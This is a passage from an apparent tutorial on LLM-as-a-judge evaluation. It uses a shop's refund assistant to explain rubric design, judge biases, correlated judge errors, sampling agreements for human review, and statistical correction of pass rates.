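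Some developers ask the judge for only a verdict. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a question about Korean fire-safety law, the fire agency's official answer and a model's answer. GPT-4o had to return 1 if the model's answer was correct and complete enough compared with the official one, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's grading tool, which it is now retiring, has the judge give a number and its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning makes a wrong verdict easier to diagnose because a person can see whether the judge misread the policy or the reply.

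Software then turns the judge's response into a record, and this step can introduce errors. OpenAI's tool records a score of 0 whenever the judge returns something other than a number. If that happened with 40 acceptable replies out of 2,000, the pass rate would fall by two percentage points even though the assistant had not changed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) confirms that judges sometimes fail to return a valid score. The shop should record these cases as "no verdict" and run them again. It should also store the judge's full response, the model's name and the rubric version so that someone can trace a strange result later.

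A model judge can give different verdicts on the same request on different days, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Norman and colleagues cite experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1.

### From a vague criterion to checkable ones

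The first criterion in the shop's original rubric, that a reply applies the refund policy correctly, leaves a lot to the judge. The judge has the policy in front of it, so it could read the missing condition about unopened goods into "You can return it within 30 days", just as the builder did. A version of the whole rubric for the judge might read:

1. Does the reply give the right decision for this customer, given the product, its condition and the order date?
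2. Does the reply itself state every condition that the customer still has to meet? Do not fill in conditions from the policy.
3. Does every deadline and amount in the reply match the policy?
4. Is every promise in the reply one that the policy makes?
5. Does the reply name the customer's next step? A link counts only if the reply explains what to do there.

The reply passes only if all five answers are yes. The first three questions replace the vague criterion, and the fifth settles the earlier doubt about bare links. The reply about the opened speaker now fails the first question, because the right decision is no.

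Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, went further and had software, rather than the judge, assign the final label. They graded AI-written reference entries field by field (author, title, year and so on). Code compared each field with trusted databases and settled 93.6% of about 23,000 fields. For the other 1,472, a judge answered yes or no to whether the value overlapped meaningfully with a correct one and, if not, whether it clearly came from a different paper. Software used the answers to label each field partially correct, substituted (taken from another paper) or fabricated.

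### Scores, pairs and checklists

A judge can grade one reply at a time, compare two replies, or work through a list of requirements separately.

| Format | What the judge does | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-output scoring | Grades one reply against the whole rubric | Pass rates | The judge may be too lenient or too severe |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two replies | Choosing between two versions | Both replies may be bad |
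| Item-by-item rubric | Answers one question per call, which software adds up | Long lists of definite requirements | More calls, and no view of the reply as a whole |

The shop wants a pass rate, so pairwise comparison is unsuitable for the first pass. A new version of the assistant could win 70% of comparisons with the old one and still give wrong refund advice half the time.

RAND compared the other two formats on sets of outputs that experts had already graded. It measured each judge's average distance from the expert grade as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 means the judge was off by one point on average. On biology questions with up to 22 required items each, separate calls helped the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.175 to 0.148. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with separate calls, with an error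 of 0.144 instead of 0.120. There were only 48 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

More elaborate rubrics often made grading less accurate. RAND had a model break the rubrics for two of its tests into a tree of weighted sub-criteria. When GPT-4.1 used the tree to grade whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, its error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. When a model instead rewrote the rubric in more detail, the error reached 0.436. These results are a reason to put the five refund questions in one call and to split them up only if a test shows a benefit. They don't count against the questions themselves, which a person wrote to settle known doubts. RAND's judges are also much weaker than today's models, which may handle long rubrics better.

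### The order and length of answers

Norman and colleagues trace the use of language models as judges to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) credits the same paper with describing three biases of such judges: self-preference, position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt) and length bias (favouring longer answers even when they are no better).

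To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same pair of outputs twice, with the order swapped. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, did this with summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Random verdicts would flip 50% of the time. Most judges leaned towards the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

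Stronger judges flip less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, flipped 32% of the time, while several releases of the much larger MiniMax flipped 12 to 15% of the time. But a judge's record on one task does not reliably predict its record on another. In Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one position only about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict changed with the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second.

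Repeating a comparison with the outputs in the same order won't reveal position bias. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias, favouring one position about 69% of the time, yet it almost always gave the same verdict when they repeated a comparison.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. This doubles the number of calls and produces more ties, but *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly in pairs of similar quality, where a tie is a reasonable result. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them consider each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65%. A judge that always answered "equal"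 would have no such disagreements, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean the judges became more accurate.

Grading one reply at a time avoids bias from the order in which replies are shown, but the order of items in the rubric may still affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for position bias in the order of the score options and of the criteria. To counter it, the paper proposes rotating them over several calls so that each appears equally often in every position.

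Length had a large effect on which of Zarei and colleagues' summaries won. The longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winning summaries were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones. When the researchers asked the models for a set length, between 40% and 93% of first drafts missed it by more than a tenth, so they had a program count the words and send drafts back until they complied. The longer summary's share of wins then fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may not have been bias, because a longer summary can include more of the article.

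Padding is a cleaner test because it adds words without adding content. *When the Judge Changes* added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers and found an effect of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. The correlations were about 0.01 or less, compared with 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. They used only one rubric and turned off the models' extended reasoning, so they don't conclude that the bias has gone.

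The shop can't trim its assistant's replies for the test, because it wants to grade what customers will read. It can add a polite but empty sentence to 50 replies and see whether any verdicts change. If they do, it can tell the judge to ignore length and repeat the test.

### Lenient and severe judges

A judge can also be too lenient or too strict, regardless of order and length. Recent studies mostly report leniency. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate a computer. The judges wrongly accepted three failures for every success they wrongly rejected, and even the strongest judge wrongly accepted about two. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that judges reliably recognise good outputs but miss many bad ones, a pattern it calls "agreeableness bias". The shop's judge has the same fault, with a sensitivity of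 95% and a specificity of 40%.

The usual remedy is to show the judge example outputs that an expert has already graded. OpenAI recommends including great, fair and poor answers. The most useful examples for the shop are borderline ones. "We accept unopened goods within 30 days" is accurate, but the owner of the opened speaker has to infer that the answer is no. The expert has to decide whether that passes and explain why.

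The mix of passing and failing examples also affects a judge's grades. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge graded answers to questions about videos. With mostly passing examples, it accepted 86% of the answers in one collection, while people accepted 56.5%. With mostly failing examples, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the human rate. A second collection showed the same pattern. The shop should therefore include at least as many failures as passes in its examples.

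Changing the prompt can alter the direction of a judge's errors without much effect on their number. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reported accuracy of 96.6% with a basic prompt and 96.0% with the longest prompt tested. On the reading that fits the published counts, the lenient share of the errors fell from 81% to 52%, or from about 330 lenient and 76 severe errors to 249 lenient and 226 severe. The longest prompt produced more errors, but the lenient and severe ones nearly cancelled out. Over roughly 12,000 verdicts, the judge would have overstated a pass rate by about 0.2 points with the longest prompt, compared with 2 points with the basic one.

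### What more judges add

If three judges each grade 20% of replies wrongly, a majority vote will be wrong on 10.4% of replies when their mistakes are unrelated, but on 20% when all three make the same mistakes.

Actual judges are closer to the second case than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes* estimated the correlation between votes at 0.94 to 0.97 in its juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 in its juries of MiniMax models, where 1 means the judges always vote together.

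Mixing model families should help, since their training and style differ more, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with other kinds of judges, including one called Decider. On 84 replies that Decider graded wrongly with high confidence, the median grade from the three language models matched Decider's wrong grade 73 times. Their median also never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results, which gives it an advantage. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best one.

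Majority voting is particularly weak against leniency, because a bad reply passes whenever most judges pass it. *Beyond Consensus* instead let a minority of judges veto a pass, but even its best version of this rule couldn't fully correct the judges' shared leniency.

A second judge is more useful to the shop for detecting mistakes, because when two judges disagree about a reply, one of them must be wrong. Two judges from different model families will probably disagree more often than two from the same family.

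### Tuning on one set and measuring on another

To tune a judge, the shop needs replies that a person has already graded without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose it has 300, chosen at random. It sets 200 aside and runs the judge on the other 100. The separate grader reads every reply on which the judge and the person differ, looks for patterns, and changes the rubric or the examples. They repeat this until the remaining disagreements look like one-offs, then freeze the prompt and run the judge once on the 200 replies not used for tuning.

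In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, a person regraded 521 of the fields that the judge had labelled and agreed with the judge on 80.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. Two causes accounted for 66 of the 102 disagreements. When an entry had the wrong type, such as "miscellaneous" for a journal article, the judge labelled the type fabricated, while the person labelled it partially correct if it was related to the right one. When an entry gave the identifier of a paper's preprint instead of its published version, the judge treated the identifier as belonging to a different paper. Without those two kinds of field, kappa was 0.84. Two more sentences in the rubric might have prevented most of the disagreements, though the researchers did not test this.

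The 200 untouched replies are needed because a prompt can fit the tuning set too closely. RAND had software search for the prompt with the lowest error on artificial graded examples. When GPT-4.1 mini used that prompt on real student essays, its error was 0.319, compared with 0.128 with the plain rubric. RAND suspects that the artificial examples did not resemble the real essays, which is a good reason to tune on real replies.

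A published score for the same judge can't replace this test either. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a collection of tasks with objectively correct answers.

The shop should report sensitivity and specificity from the 200 replies. Specificity depends only on the bad replies. If 40 of the 200 are bad and the judge catches 16, its specificity is 40%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Measuring it to within 10 points would take about 100 bad replies, or roughly 500 replies in all.

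If the shop rewrites the rubric after a poor result and tests again on the same 200 replies, it is tuning the rubric to those replies and needs new ones for a fair measurement. Norman and colleagues also warn that providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so the shop should repeat the test from time to time even if it has changed nothing itself.

### Errors that lean one way

If a judge's false passes and false fails were equally common, they would cancel out in the pass rate. The legal study shows how far from equal they can be. Two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers by hand and compared their verdicts with those of the judge, which was also GPT-4o:

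| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the judge wrongly failed 12 answers for every one it wrongly passed. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 97%, almost the reverse of the figures for the shop's lenient judge. It marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the people accepted 72.0%. Grading ten times as many answers would make the 62.1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 72.0%.

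The severity is surprising because the model was grading its own answers, and self-preference would make it lenient. Chae, Yeom and colleagues offer two explanations. The judge rejected some answers as too unspecific, although people accepted them as correct, and it rejected others for giving more detail than the official answer. If the shop's approved reply serves as the reference and is two sentences long, a judge may likewise treat any further correct detail as a mistake. The rubric should state that a reply may differ from the reference as long as it agrees with the policy.

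The citation judge was also severe. In 60 of the 102 disagreements, it called a value fabricated or substituted when the person considered it partially correct, and the reverse happened in only 13. In the other 29, they disagreed about whether the value was fabricated or substituted. The disagreements hardly affected the study's results, because code had already graded most of the fields. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's on the 521 fields changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

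A judge with a small average error can still grade consistently too high or too low. In RAND's four tests, the average error of the best judge for each test ranged from 0.038, on logs of AI agents ordering DNA, to 0.12, on the biology questions. Grades that are one point too high and one point too low count the same in this measure, so a judge with an error of 0.12 could get the average grade exactly right or be off by 12% of the scale.

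A lean matters less when the shop only wants to know which of two systems is better, provided that it is the same for both. If it differs, the judge can pick the wrong system. In this invented example, the judge grades 1,000 replies from each version of the assistant and is wrong about exactly 100 of each:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 800 | 840 |
| False fails | 20 | 80 |
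| False passes | 80 | 20 |
| Replies the judge passes | 860 | 780 |

The new version is better by four points, but the judge scores it eight points lower. This could happen if the new version gave more detail than the reference answers and the judge penalised it for that. Checking the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 90% accurate on both versions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) takes the general point from epidemiology, where researchers have long known that a medical test distorts a comparison between groups if its sensitivity or specificity differs between them.

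*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that real rankings of AI systems depended on which model did the judging. It also cites research on ranking texts in which judges disagreed mainly about pairs of similar quality, so a ranking is more likely to stay the same under a different judge when the gap between two systems is wide. The shop's two versions will usually be close in quality. Before relying on the judge to choose between them, the shop should have a person grade a sample of replies from each version and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

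## Sending people the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements

A person who grades 200 random replies learns how often a judge is wrong, but spends most of the time on easy replies that the judge got right. The shop can direct people to the more doubtful replies by adding a second grader to the first pass. People then read the replies on which the two graders disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

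### The routing rule

Both graders use the same rubric, and neither sees the other's verdict. Software compares the verdicts and sorts the replies into three groups:

| First-pass verdicts | What people read | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, one fail | Every reply | Nothing is left over |
| Both pass | A random sample | The pass stands for now |
| Both fail | A random sample | The fail stands for now |

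The shop samples the double passes and the double fails separately because a bad reply that both graders passed makes the assistant look better than it is, while a good reply that both failed makes it look worse. Double fails are also scarce. If 1,500 replies pass twice and 260 fail twice, a single sample of 200 from all the agreements would include only about 30 double fails.

Software should pick the sample at random from the complete list of agreements. A person who picks replies that look suspicious will find more mistakes than is typical, and the first 150 on the list may all come from the same week. The software then shuffles the sampled agreements with the disagreements and hides the verdicts, because a reader who knew that two judges had already passed a reply might read it less carefully.

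### Which two graders

Two model judges, ideally from different suppliers, are the cheapest pair for most teams because a second judge costs only a few dollars more.

A person and a judge work well together when people already read every output for another reason. If the shop's staff approve each reply before it goes out, their approvals can serve as one set of verdicts, and a judge can supply the other. Someone else should settle the disagreements so that the staff aren't reviewing their own decisions. The shop still has to sample the agreements, because a judge and an employee may both overlook a missing condition even when they know the policy.

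The third option is to pair a judge with a code check, which can catch mistakes that language models miss. For example, the code could fail any reply that mentions the 30-day window but not the word "unopened". It wouldn't fill in the missing condition from memory, as a model might. But it would also fail "You have 30 days if the box is still sealed", which is a good reply.

A strict code check can produce a lot of these false fails. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from native speakers of 51 languages and tested AI models on them. Code that accepted only the riddle writer's own answer rejected about 47% of the responses that the researchers finally scored as correct. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The listed answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. The code rejected "Schicksalstag der Deutschen"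 ("the Germans' day of fate"), but a native speaker accepted it.

If the shop paired a check like this with a judge, people would spend much of their time overruling the code. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the code as a filter, accepting exact matches as correct and sending most of the other responses to native speakers or a pair of judges.

### Why the disagreements deserve a person

The same study shows that judges tend to disagree on answers that are difficult to grade. Its judges were Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and two native speakers independently graded 4,018 of the answers. Where the judges disagreed, the two people also disagreed 27% of the time. That was 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed, which works out to about 3%.

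This comparison measures how hard the replies were to grade rather than how often the judges were wrong. It suggests the routing rule sends people the replies that most need careful thought. It also means one person's ruling on a disagreement is less certain than a ruling on an ordinary reply.

The number of disagreements can be small. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar routine for testing a new model on their riddles. Code grades the simplest cases, answers that earlier models also gave keep their existing human grades, and two judges grade the rest. Native speakers then read the answers that remain unresolved, roughly 100 to 115 for a leading model, or less than 2% of its answers. They also recommend extra human review in communities where the judges often differ from people, but not a review of a random sample of the agreements everywhere.

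The researchers left unresolved answers out of their own accuracy figures. These were only 1.78% of all responses, so omitting them could not have changed overall accuracy by more than about two points. Doing the same could distort the shop's figures more. If its judges disagree on 240 of 2,000 replies, leaving those out would remove 12% of the replies, including many of the hardest.

### Mistakes that both judges make

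Reviewing only the disagreements misses any mistake that both judges make, and the judges in the riddle study shared about two-thirds of their errors.

In some of the shared errors, the judges were too lenient. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Favouritism within a model family can't fully explain this, because the DeepSeek judge also accepted these answers. Strong models may give more convincing wrong answers.

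Each judge also rejected 25 to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the listed one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. If the shop gives two judges the same approved reply as a reference, both may reject a good reply that solves the customer's problem another way.

Choosing graders with different designs may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. They are cheap to add alongside a language model, since the language models in the study cost 16 to 357 times as much to run. But when the decision model Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. The language models also tended to repeat the confident mistakes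 of the other decision model, Decider, as described earlier.

These are the mistakes that a team is least likely to catch. A team that asked for a second opinion only when the decision model was unsure would never check them, and even a second opinion on every case would usually repeat the error. The study tested combinations that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. Even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight, the best combination beat the most accurate single judge by only 2.7 percentage points.

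Some of these errors may come from the rubric. On six of the seven collections that used graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower grades on average than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the rubric. If so, adding a sentence to the rubric could correct every judge at once, but the team would first need human grades to notice the problem.

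### How many errors agreement can hide

Two judges can agree on almost everything and still make many of the same errors. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 AI models would help with scientific misconduct, such as inventing results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the model had refused or complied in each of 20,548 responses, and they agreed on 96.3% of them.

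Three people also graded about 1,000 of the responses, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the human label. GPT-5.5 matched that label on 90.8% of the responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%, so the two judges agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the human majority.

From these figures we can estimate how often both judges were wrong. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 9.2% of responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8.5%. Adding the two percentages counts every shared error twice. It counts every disagreement once, because each response had only two possible verdicts, so exactly one judge was wrong whenever they differed. The judges disagreed on 3.7% of responses. If *b* is the share on which both were wrong, then

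9.2 + 8.5 = 2*b* + 3.7

*b* = (9.2 + 8.5 − 3.7) / 2 = 7.0

By this estimate, both judges were wrong on 7.0% of all responses, or about one in 14 of the responses they agreed on. With three or more possible verdicts, two judges could disagree and both be wrong, so the formula would give a lower bound on how often both were wrong.

The result is approximate because the three percentages come from different samples. The agreement rate covers the 20,548 responses, while the comparisons with people cover 997 responses for one judge and 973 for the other. If the judges disagreed more often on the responses that people graded, the estimate would fall by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of disagreement.

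Even so, the errors overlap. If they had been independent, both judges would have been wrong on only 0.8% of responses and would have disagreed on about 16%. Having a person settle every disagreement would have resolved the 3.7% of responses on which the judges disagreed, but not the 7.0% on which both were wrong.

The overlap also depended on how the user worded the request. The most overt requests made the misconduct plain, as when a researcher asked whether to calculate the missing results of an unfinished experiment from the trend and put them in a table. A covert version asked how to write up the experiment so that the gap would not weaken the paper's story. The most covert requests sounded more natural and asked for a finished piece of work, and the benign ones asked for honest help. The last column applies the formula to each type:

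| Type of request | Judges agreed | GPT-5.5 matched people | Claude Opus 4.7 matched people | Both judges wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 96.3% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 10% |
| Overt | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Covert | 92.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 19% |
| Most covert | 96.7% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 1% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 1% |

People graded only about 200 responses of each type, so the estimates are rough. But the judges agreed almost equally often on the most overt and most covert requests, even though they shared errors on about 10% of one type and 1% of the other. So the shop can't infer from the agreement rate how many errors the judges share.

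Many of these errors may have been close calls. All three people agreed on only 77% of the covert responses and 80% of the most overt ones, compared with at least 92% of every other type. When people disagree, two judges that both give the minority's answer are both counted as wrong. The shop would still want to know about these cases, because they show where its rubric is unclear.

### A mistake from medical testing

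Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago, when they often had to evaluate a new test for an infection by comparing it with an older, unreliable one. A common solution, called discrepant analysis, was to run both tests on everyone, use a third, better test only on patients whose results conflicted, and treat matching results as correct. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticised this practice, which many researchers had used to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia, for biasing estimates of a test's accuracy.

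The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, later gave an invented example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients. A third test, which the example treats as correct, agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disagreements. If researchers assume all 211 agreements are correct, the new test appears to be right about 219 of the 220 patients and to miss only one of 46 who have the condition.

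But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients, missing six who had the condition and flagging one who didn't. The new test was actually right about 212 patients and missed seven of the 51 who had the condition. Its sensitivity was therefore 86%, while discrepant analysis gives 98%.

The method can only make the new test look better, because the third test may turn disagreements into correct results for the new test while wrong agreements go unchecked. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would improve the apparent results.

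According to the FDA's nonbinding guidance, researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity without bias only if they check at least some of the agreements, using the best available method. Repeating either of the original tests on the disagreements gives no useful information about accuracy. Likewise, the shop should not ask either judge to regrade a reply to settle a disagreement. A third model judge would be a poor substitute for a person because it may share the errors of the first two.

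Later medical work takes the same view. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives discrepant testing as an example of how a study can introduce bias. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers used a third test on 86 conflicting results. It supported the new system 55 times and the older one 31 times. The researchers did not change any results, explaining that they had used the third test only on disagreements and that it had weaknesses of its own.

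The remedy was to check a random sample of the agreements too. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) credit the idea to Meier, who had proposed it the year before without a way to analyse the results, and they supply a method. Researchers divide the patients into four groups according to the two tests' results and use the third test on a random sample from each. They then estimate how many patients have the condition by multiplying the share of each sample that has it by the size of the group and adding the results.

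In their invented example, the third test is perfect and the researchers use it on 800 of 3,000 specimens, 200 from each of the four groups. They estimate that the new test has a sensitivity of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Treating the older test as correct would have given 90%. Without the four groups, they would have needed to use the third test on about 1,450 specimens to get the same precision.

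### The refund answers, worked through

The shop can use the same method to estimate its assistant's pass rate. Suppose its two judges both pass 1,500 of the 2,000 answers, both fail 260 and disagree on 240. People read all 240 disagreements, 150 of the answers both judges passed and 50 of the answers both failed. They find nine bad answers among the 150 and five good ones among the 50.

| First-pass verdicts | Answers | People read | People passed | Estimated good answers |
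|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,500 | 150 | 141 | 1,500 × 141/150 = 1,410 |
| Both fail | 260 | 50 | 5 | 260 × 5/50 = 26 |
| Disagree | 240 | 240 | 130 | 130 |
| Total | 2,000 | 440 | 276 | 1,566 |

The estimated pass rate is 1,566 / 2,000, or 78.3%. At three minutes an answer, people spend 22 hours reading instead of 100.

The shop estimates the overall pass rate by weighting the answers that people read. Each sampled double pass counts as ten answers, each sampled double fail as 5.2, and each disagreement as one. Without weighting, the pass rate would be 276 of 440, or 63%, which is far too low because people read every disagreement but only a tenth of the double passes.

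If the shop had reviewed only the disagreements, it would have counted all 1,500 double passes as good and all 260 double fails as bad. With the 130 good answers from the disagreements, the pass rate would have been 81.5%. The sample suggests that about 90 of the double passes are bad and 26 of the double fails are good. Correcting both errors removes a net 64 answers from the good total and lowers the pass rate by 3.2 points.

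The margin of error comes entirely from the two samples, because people read all of the disagreements. For the double passes, the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is

1,500 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 150) × √(1 − 150/1,500) ≈ 27.6 answers

The last part of the formula reduces the figure slightly because people have already read a tenth of the group. The same calculation for the double fails gives

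260 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) × √(1 − 50/260) ≈ 9.9 answers

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(27.6² + 9.9²), or about 29.3 answers. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 57 answers, or 2.9 percentage points. The pass rate for these 2,000 answers is probably between 75.4% and 81.2%. The 81.5% estimate from reviewing only the disagreements is just above that range.

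This margin applies to the 2,000 answers the assistant has already given. To estimate how the assistant will do with similar customers in future, the shop has to allow for chance in which 2,000 questions it received. The formula from Hawkins and colleagues then gives a margin of about 3.4 points.

The shop could skip the second judge and have people read 440 answers chosen at random from all 2,000. This would also give an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, with a margin about half a point wider, so the routing rule is only modestly better for that purpose. The routing rule also has a person settle the 240 answers on which the judges disagreed, so the shop can correct those individually. The best way to divide people's time among the three groups depends on the budget and on where the errors are.

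The same weighting shows how good each judge is. Suppose the first judge passed 150 of the 240 disagreements, and people passed 95 of those and failed 55. The second judge passed the other 90, and people passed 35 of those and failed 55. The first judge failed all 90, so it was right about the 55 that people failed. It also correctly failed an estimated 234 of the double fails, for a total of 289. About 434 of the 2,000 answers are bad, so the first judge's specificity is 289/434, or 67%.

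If the shop had assumed that every agreement was correct, it would have counted only 370 bad answers and credited the first judge with catching 315 of them, a specificity of 85%. As in the FDA's example, this mistake would make the judge seem better than it is, because nobody would have looked for the bad answers that both judges passed.

### When the sample contains no errors

If people had found no bad answers among the 150 sampled double passes, the formula would wrongly give that group a margin of error of zero. The other 1,350 answers in the group, which nobody read, could still include bad ones.

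By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the error rate in the whole group is probably no higher than 3/*n*. For a sample of 150 double passes, that limit is 2%. If 2% of the double passes were bad, the chance of drawing 150 good ones in a row would be about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. A higher error rate would make a sample with no errors even less likely.

If up to 2% of the 1,500 double passes are wrong, that is up to 30 answers, which would lower the overall pass rate by up to 1.5 points. To bring the limit down to 1%, people would have to read 300 double passes and find no errors. If they read 50 double fails and found no errors, the error rate there could still be as high as 6%, or about 16 good answers that both judges had failed.

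Small spot checks are weak evidence that judges are reliable. In the misconduct study, both judges were wrong on an estimated 7.3% of the responses on which they agreed. At that rate, someone who checked 20 agreements would find no errors about 22% of the time and might conclude that the judges were reliable. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as 15% even when 20 checks find no errors.

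### When the sample contains errors

The shop first needs to use the nine bad answers in its estimate, not just correct them. If it changed those nine to fails, changed the five good double fails to passes and left the other agreements alone, it would report 1,626 good answers, or 81.3%, almost the same as if it had never checked the agreements. The nine bad answers matter mainly because they suggest there are about 81 more among the unread double passes.

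People should then look for a pattern. Suppose six of the nine answers tell customers who have opened a product that they can return it within 30 days. Both judges are probably filling in the missing condition from the policy. The separate grader can add this case to the rubric as an example of a failure and run both judges again on all 2,000 answers. Many of the bad double passes should become disagreements or double fails. Because the groups will have changed, the shop needs to draw new samples before it calculates another pass rate.

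If the shop can't wait for a new rubric, people can read every double pass that concerns an opened product. The shop then doesn't need to estimate the error rate for that group. It should draw a fresh sample from the remaining double passes. It separated the opened products because they accounted for so many of the errors in the old sample, so the rest of that sample would make the other answers look too good.

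If the errors have nothing obvious in common, the shop can replace one of the judges, preferably with a model from another supplier or a code check that targets the missed errors, and see whether the new pair shares fewer mistakes. It can also have people read more of the agreements. If a single bad answer could be very costly, for example by promising a large refund that the shop does not owe, an estimate of the pass rate is not enough. People would have to read the other 1,350 double passes, which would take another 67.5 hours.

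The shop should sample the agreements every time it grades a new version of the assistant, even if earlier samples were clean. If the number of disagreements falls from 240 to 100, the assistant may be giving clearer answers, or an update to one judge may have made it share more of the other's mistakes.

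## Correcting the model's score and deciding how many outputs to check

With two judges and a weighted sample, the shop could estimate its pass rate without bias. If it has only one judge, it has to correct that judge's score. Suppose the shop has tightened the rubric, so that the judge catches 60% of bad replies instead of 40%, and the judge passes 83% of the 2,000 replies. A person also grades 200 other replies, drawn at random from the same weeks, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

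| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 152 | 16 | 168 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge's sensitivity is 152/160, or 95%, and its specificity is 24/40, or 60%.

### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

The replies that a judge passes are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it misses. If *p* is the true share of good replies and *q* is the share the judge passes, then

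*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.83 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.43 / 0.55, or 78.2%. The judge's score was almost five points too high.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that the same judge can overstate a low pass rate and understate a high one. The shop's judge would be right on average if about 89% of replies were good, because its false passes and false fails would then cancel out. If 95% were good, it would pass only about 92%.

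The corrected rate needs a margin of error that allows for chance in the judge's score, its sensitivity and its specificity. Lee and colleagues give the standard error as approximately

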